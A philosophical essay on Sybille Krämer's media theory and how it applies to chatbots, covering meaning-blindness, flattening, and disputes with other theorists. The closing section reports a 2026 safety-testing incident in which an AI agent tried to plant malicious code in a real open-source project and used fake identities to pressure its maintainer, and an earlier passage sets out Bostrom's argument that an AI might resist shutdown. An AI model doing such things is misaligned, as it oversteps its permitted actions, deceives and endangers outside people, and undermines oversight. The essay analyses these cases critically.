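In the following decade Krämer began to doubt that media make worlds. In the lecture *Was ist ein Medium?*, Krämer (2005) attacks "media generativism", the belief that media produce the messages they convey. She traces this belief to early modern Europeans, who claimed for themselves the creative power they had ascribed to God. After later philosophers undermined this confident view of humans, theorists attributed the same power to signs and media.

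Krämer contrasts the creator with the messenger, who acts on someone else's behalf and stands between two parties. Her examples of messengers include angels, viruses, money, psychoanalysts and witnesses. A witness connects a person who saw an accident with a court that did not. Money connects someone who owns a thing with someone who wants it, by expressing quite different goods in a single quantity. In each case the messenger connects two unlike sides, and transmission runs in one direction. Transmission does not remove the difference between them. After the testimony the judges know more, but they still did not see the accident and have to decide whether to trust the witness. Infection is the exception, since it makes the healthy organism like the sick one.

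In *Medium, Bote, Übertragung* (2008), Krämer developed the lecture into a general theory. She distinguishes two ideas of communication, which she calls, with some irony, the "postal" and the "erotic". In the erotic idea, people talk to reach agreement and ideally end up speaking with one voice, so a medium between them only gets in the way. In the postal idea, a medium connects people across a distance without removing the distance. Krämer thinks much of the communication that communities and cultures depend on is postal. She had made a similar point about print and the internet around 2000, denying that fast replies abolish the distance between writer and reader.

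In *Krämer, Sybille* (2009), a severe review of the book, Ramming objects that Krämer gives up McLuhan's insight for a transparent medium that recedes behind its message, and that she never says what is wrong with the two extremes she avoids. The second objection seems justified for the Vienna lecture, because a history of how people came to believe in creative media does not show that they were mistaken. The first is too simple, because Krämer had already described media as inconspicuous in 1998, and the later book still has a chapter on reading traces.

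Ramming has a better objection, drawn from Krämer's own early work. In *Berechenbare Vernunft*, Krämer showed that mathematicians could form infinitely small quantities methodically only after they introduced formal notation into algebra. The notation first made these quantities available, so it did not carry them from one side to another as a messenger would. Symbolic machines therefore fit the messenger model badly, and a computer can carry out whatever a symbolic machine can.

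Krämer concedes that computers process data more than they transmit them, and that they transform an order, whereas a messenger should preserve it and deliver the message undamaged. She accepts that her model will convince only if transmission can also be creative. According to Ramming, part of her answer is the map, which enables people to find their way in unfamiliar country. On this view, a medium is creative because of the possibilities it gives people, not because it supplies content. The headset partly fits this view, since it connects an architect with a client without making the client an architect. But the view round the corner didn't exist until the computer calculated it, so the computer also supplied some of the content.

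## Does the argument still hold for chatbots?

A headset shows a client a building that an architect designed, but nobody has written the answers a chatbot gives. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next. In *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?* (2025), Krämer asks how such programs can give apt and sometimes complex answers if they neither understand language nor have access to the world. The article appeared in an issue of the journal *Philosophy & Digitality* that she edited with the philosopher Christoph Durt.

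Krämer agrees with those who think that chatbots are "meaning-blind", operating on signs by form or statistics without interpreting them. They usually mean this as a criticism, but Krämer thinks meaning-blindness is a productive force, because people have long done important intellectual work by temporarily ignoring what their signs mean.

### Does a machine help because it is different?

Krämer gives two reasons for avoiding anthropomorphism. One is that it often goes with apocalyptic fears of AI. The other is that if we explain a chatbot by its likeness to people, we have to ask whether it has concepts, beliefs or even consciousness, and we look to the philosophy of mind for answers. She wants to describe chatbots in terms of media and technology instead. Neither reason shows that descriptions of chatbots in human terms are false, so her case depends on how well her alternative works.

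Krämer's alternative starts from hammers, washing machines and aeroplanes, which people use successfully although none of them resembles a person. She concludes that difference, not similarity, is the condition for interacting with machines. Her examples show only that similarity is unnecessary. To show that difference helps, she needs a machine that succeeds because it works differently from people, such as the one she describes Turing developing against Enigma, the cipher machine the German navy used for its radio messages. The Germans believed that no human being could break the code. Krämer thinks they were right about human beings, but Turing's machine exploited letter statistics, which people ignore when they read.

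People can use a chatbot without learning a programming language because its sentences resemble theirs, so it still depends on similarity in this respect. Krämer's claim is therefore more convincing about how the machine produces sentences than about the sentences themselves.

### Flattening

Krämer calls the older human practice behind this the "cultural technique of flattening", an idea she had already used in a Cologne lecture, *Die Nicht-Vernunft der Chatbots* (2024). People live in three dimensions but put much of what they know and plan on surfaces they treat as flat, from cave paintings and maps to smartphone screens. They give up depth to gain an overview. A historian's timeline, for example, turns a sequence of events into positions on a page, so a reader can compare centuries at a glance. In terms of Krämer's messenger model, the surface mediates between the three dimensions of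 space and the one dimension of time.

People can also arrange signs on a surface without interpreting them, as when a clerk alphabetizes index cards in a language she cannot read. Krämer takes a more important example from Leibniz, who saw that the same algebraic equations express geometry if the letters stand for figures, arithmetic if they stand for numbers, and logic if they stand for concepts. If the rules had depended on what the letters meant, each field would have needed its own rules. Ignoring meaning makes the technique general as well as easy, which is the best reason for calling meaning-blindness productive.

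Somebody has to put the meaning back into a computer's output. An airport display shows only letters and digits until passengers read them as referring to actual planes. Krämer describes interpretation as restoring the missing dimension of depth, and she thinks people can hardly use AI productively without it.

She also calls the computer a surface technology, but flatness probably doesn't matter so much here. Turing remarked in 1936 that the two dimensions of paper are not essential to computing, and he replaced the page with a one-dimensional tape. Language models use spaces with thousands of dimensions. On the page, on the tape and in the model, signs have definite positions and a rule can operate on them without interpretation. Krämer's argument about meaning-blindness requires only this, so it holds even if "flattening" is partly a metaphor.

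### Where the model puts "Bank"

The German word *Bank* can mean a financial institution or a bench. Krämer uses it to explain how a language model replaces meaning with distances it can calculate.

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token gets a list of numbers, which we can picture as the coordinates of a point. During training, the computer adjusts these and many other numbers to better predict the next token in a huge collection of texts. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up near each other.

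Here is a simplified version with two coordinates and invented numbers. *Kredit* (credit) is at (9, 1), *Kunde* (customer) at (8, 2) and *Teich* (pond) at (1, 9). *Bank* is at (5, 5), equally far from credit and pond. In a sentence about a customer who wants credit from a *Bank*, the model calculates how much weight each neighbouring word should have and mixes the neighbours' coordinates into those of *Bank*. If *Bank* itself has a weight of 0.4, *Kredit* 0.4 and *Kunde* 0.2, then its new coordinates are:

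- first coordinate: 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2
- second coordinate: 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8

The distance from *Bank* to *Kredit* has fallen from about 5.7 to 2.5, while the distance to *Teich* (pond) has risen from 5.7 to 8.8. A word like "interest" is now a more likely continuation than "ducks". In a sentence about trees and playing children, the same procedure would move *Bank* towards *Teich*. In both cases the model only moves a point, and the reader thinks of the building or the bench.

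A real model repeats such steps many times, with thousands of coordinates for each token. Krämer writes that the space has as many axes as the model has parameters, but it has only as many as each token has coordinates. The parameters are the billions of adjustable numbers in the whole model. Her mistake doesn't affect her main point.

Another of her examples is more troublesome for her argument. She expects that a model trained on enough texts about European geography could work out the distance between Palermo and Berlin even if none of the texts mentioned it. This illustrates the productive force well, because the machine makes explicit what nobody had written down. But we would say that a person who could do this knew something about Europe. In a study in the same issue, Hadi Asghari and Filip Biały tested seven language models on theories of justice. Durt and Krämer report in their *Introduction*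 that the models differed greatly, that one showed sophisticated comprehension, and that the results suggest such models may have internal conceptual maps with which they reason about new cases.

Krämer can reply that a map inside a machine is still a set of distances, and that nobody inside the machine reads it. This position is coherent, but it means we can no longer use "meaning-blind" to predict which tasks a chatbot will fail at, as many people who use the word want to do.

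The regularities that the model uses come from people who did not know they were producing them. Krämer calls these regularities a "cultural unconscious" in alphabetic writing. They also fit her 1998 concept of the trace, because nobody intended them. A language model works almost entirely with such traces, which a human reader notices only now and then.

### What changed after the 1990s

Krämer still explains what happens between people and devices, not what a single device can do. The cycle she describes includes the writers of the training texts, the "click workers" whose feedback teaches the model to answer acceptably, and the users who think up good prompts.

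But her vocabulary has changed. In 1997 she treated artificial intelligence as a myth, and now she speaks of an alien kind of machine intelligence. She also writes that language models are among the software that develops non-human forms of meaning and understanding. This is hard to reconcile with meaning-blindness unless "meaning" has two senses, one for people and one for machines. Esposito, who also wrote for the issue, thinks any comparison of AI with intelligence is misleading, even when people fear AI as an "alien mind". Esposito's objection also applies to Krämer, because calling an intelligence "alien" denies the likeness that the word "intelligence" suggests.

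Krämer has also changed what she calls the medium. In 1998 it was the computer, but in 2025 she says it is written everyday language, which users and machines share. Programmers used to write to machines in formal code and to each other in ordinary sentences, but a chatbot accepts ordinary sentences. She compares such a text to the duck-rabbit drawing discussed by Wittgenstein, whose lines can be seen as either animal but not as a tortoise. Similarly, a written sentence really does divide both into words with meanings, which people work with, and into tokens without meanings, which machines work with.

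If language is the medium, Krämer's comparison with libraries suggests what the computer has become. A library gives individuals access to knowledge that none of them could survey, and a chatbot does something similar with a large part of what people have written. It therefore mediates between one person and a collective, which she could not say of ELIZA on her earlier account. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot composes a new text, whereas a library provides the book as the author wrote it.

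### The dispute with Gunkel and Fazi

Krämer thinks that two other contributors reintroduce the human model. In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel answers critics who dismiss chatbots for having no access to the things that words refer to. He calls this complaint "logocentric" because it assumes that writing stands for speech, speech for thoughts, and thoughts for things in the world. He argues that readers make the meaning of a text, whoever or whatever wrote it, and that words have meaning through their differences from other words. A dictionary, for instance, explains words only with more words. Gunkel thinks this was always true of writing and that chatbots reveal it.

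Krämer accepts the criticism of logocentrism but objects that Gunkel makes the chatbot a model of human language, just as early researchers made the computer a model of the human mind. She argues that people do not live in a purely textual universe, because they have bodies and depend on other bodies and an environment.

Gunkel could answer that he compares texts, not their producers. He agrees with the critics that ChatGPT does not understand conversation, and denies only that this makes its output meaningless. This is close to Krämer's own view that readers restore the missing depth. He could also ask whether she thinks words need a living speaker to have meaning, a view that would take her back to logocentrism. She has a good reply, which is that bodies matter to what people do with words even if they don't give the words their meaning. For example, someone who reads that the stove is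 hot can keep their hand away from it.

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi goes further than Gunkel. *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024) draws on Kant's idea of synthesis, in which a mind combines many representations into a whole. Fazi argues that language models do something comparable when they relate tokens to each other in a single structure. She calls this "synoptic computing" and treats the result as real language, not an imitation. Krämer likes the idea of synopsis, since a flat surface also offers an overview, but she objects that Kant and Hegel were describing human thought. She prefers to trace language models back to Ramon Llull and Leibniz, who sought knowledge by systematically combining symbols. She admits that the models don't fully fit this tradition, because such combination needs a formal language in which the parts determine the whole, and token statistics no longer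 works that way.

In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi responds to the media theorist Shane Denson, not to Krämer, but much of her response would also apply to Krämer. She argues that Kant's subject is a logical condition of knowledge and need not be a human being. The unity of a language model is "that of a structure, not of a self", and real outputs do not imply that the machine understands anything. This answers the charge of anthropomorphism fairly well, because Fazi uses the form of an argument about minds without treating the model as a person.

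Their disagreement about worlds is harder to settle. Suppose a chatbot writes that a train runs from Berlin to Palermo, when no such train exists. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, holds that the models behind chatbots work on the one world we all share. According to Fazi, he argues that we could not otherwise call such an invention an error. Fazi replies that it is an error only for us, because the sentence fits the model's own internal world. Krämer suggests reading Fazi as describing two perspectives on one world, but Fazi had already ruled this out by distinguishing the machines' world, the humans' world and a shared one. Krämer's version seems preferable here, because a passenger waiting for the train needs to know that the sentence is false, and its fit with other sentences inside the model doesn't help with that.

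### Do fears of AI depend on seeing it as human?

HeiCAD's *Beyond Human-Machine Competition*, the announcement of Krämer's 2026 keynote in Düsseldorf, summarizes her latest position. She traces the idea that computers should mimic the human mind to a misunderstanding at Dartmouth. People came to see machines as competitors, and now that AI succeeds, they fear it will overwhelm them. She suggests seeing AI as a developing cultural technique that changes how people deal with knowledge, as writing and printing did.

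In the 2025 article, Krämer had put the point about fear more sharply, writing that anthropomorphism is often the framework for an apocalyptic attitude that sees AI as a superior rival and expects it to disempower people. The claim fits films in which robots resent their makers. She offers no evidence of how often it is true outside film, and it does not fit one of the best-known arguments about AI risk.

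The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out that argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine might have no goal except calculating the digits of pi, and Bostrom warns against expecting it to have human motives. His second thesis, that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, explains why such a machine could be dangerous. It could calculate more digits if it had more computers and if nobody switched it off, so it could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them.

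Krämer could object that the word "goal" applies only to human beings. But Bostrom's argument needs only the limited sense in which a chess program has the goal of checkmate. If its opponent blocks one attack, the program finds another, and it needs no inner life to do so. Krämer and Bostrom both start from the differences between machines and people, but she expects fruitful cooperation and he sees a reason for caution. Those differences alone support neither conclusion. A pocket calculator, for example, does not understand meaning at all, but it is safe because it does so little.

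### A theorem signed by Claude

Krämer has not discussed the following two events of 2026, but they are good tests of her concepts. On 2 December the American company Anthropic released a mathematical paper signed by its AI model Claude. The paper is only five pages long, as Antipov notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026), and settles a problem that had been open for decades.

Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains the background. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. Such a line is an "invariant subspace", and mathematicians use these to break a transformation into simpler parts. The open question concerned Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians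 wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

Meaning-blindness explains well how a computer can check the proof. Claude's result also exists in Lean, a formal language for proofs, and Go Check Yourself ran it successfully through three independent checking programs (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The check doesn't require knowing what a Hilbert space is. Krämer writes that in written arithmetic, truth becomes reducible to correctness, and the same holds here. But a checker can confirm a theorem without establishing that it is the theorem people wanted, so interpretation is still needed. In the audit,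 Go Check Yourself unfolded the definitions to make sure that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, and not merely about the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

Calling the model a "medium" or "meaning-blind" doesn't explain how it found the operator. The rules of logic allow endlessly many steps at every point, and nearly all of them lead nowhere. Krämer explains surprising outputs by saying that models extract what is implicit in their training texts. The necessary techniques may have been implicit there, but mathematicians had the same literature and did not find the operator. To explain the discovery, we would need to know how the model selects promising steps. That explanation might or might not include something that deserves to be called mathematical understanding, so it is too early to call the model "blind".

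The model's name on the paper causes less trouble than one might expect. Noema's *David J. Gunkel* summarises Gunkel's thesis that the meaning of a piece of writing does not depend on the author's identity, even if the author is not human. That is especially plausible in mathematics, where readers can check a proof without trusting its author. But Krämer argued in the 1990s that to have a mind is to answer for what one does, and a model's name on a paper does not identify anyone who answers for it, though the Anthropic researchers who read and confirmed its argument can do so.

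Krämer's approach also improves on some of Anthropic's own language. Anthropic (2026) wrote of an earlier result that Claude was "surprised by its own finding" and sceptical at first, and that it reached the result after some encouraging prompts. In Krämer's terms, the model produced sentences that expressed doubt and continued after receiving further sentences. This description draws as much attention to the prompts as to the doubt. The word "sceptical" is still useful to the next person deciding what to type.

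### The maintainer and the false accounts

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing what AI agents can do in cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, lists 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It also created fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, as Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

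The idea of a shared medium explains how this kind of pressure is possible. People who collaborate on software online often know each other only as names and sentences, the "cipher existences" that Krämer described in 2000. A program that writes everyday language can therefore appear as several people at once, and the maintainer imagines the people behind the names. Krämer's attention to the whole interplay is also useful because it includes the testers' decisions about internet access and filters, which a report that a model "went rogue" can easily leave out.

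But nobody involved had asked for false accounts, and the maintainer had never agreed to take part. A messenger acts on someone else's behalf. Here the testers set the task, but the program chose a means they had not approved. Krämer's concept of a medium does not obviously cover a device that does this.

AISI at first described the problem in human terms. It said it could not be certain when the agent "understood" that its actions were real, or how far the agent "believed" that it was in a fictional scenario (quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*). In October AISI followed up with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack.

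The term "meaning-blind" suggests why the question about belief is so hard to answer. Krämer holds that chatbots operate in a purely textual universe, and a real maintainer's message may contain the same words as one the testers made up. But this agent could also open an account and write to a stranger, so its text reached people outside that universe. The term also doesn't explain why the model would press the maintainer instead of stopping. The thin notion of a goal explains this better, because it lets us predict that a program will look for a way around an obstacle.
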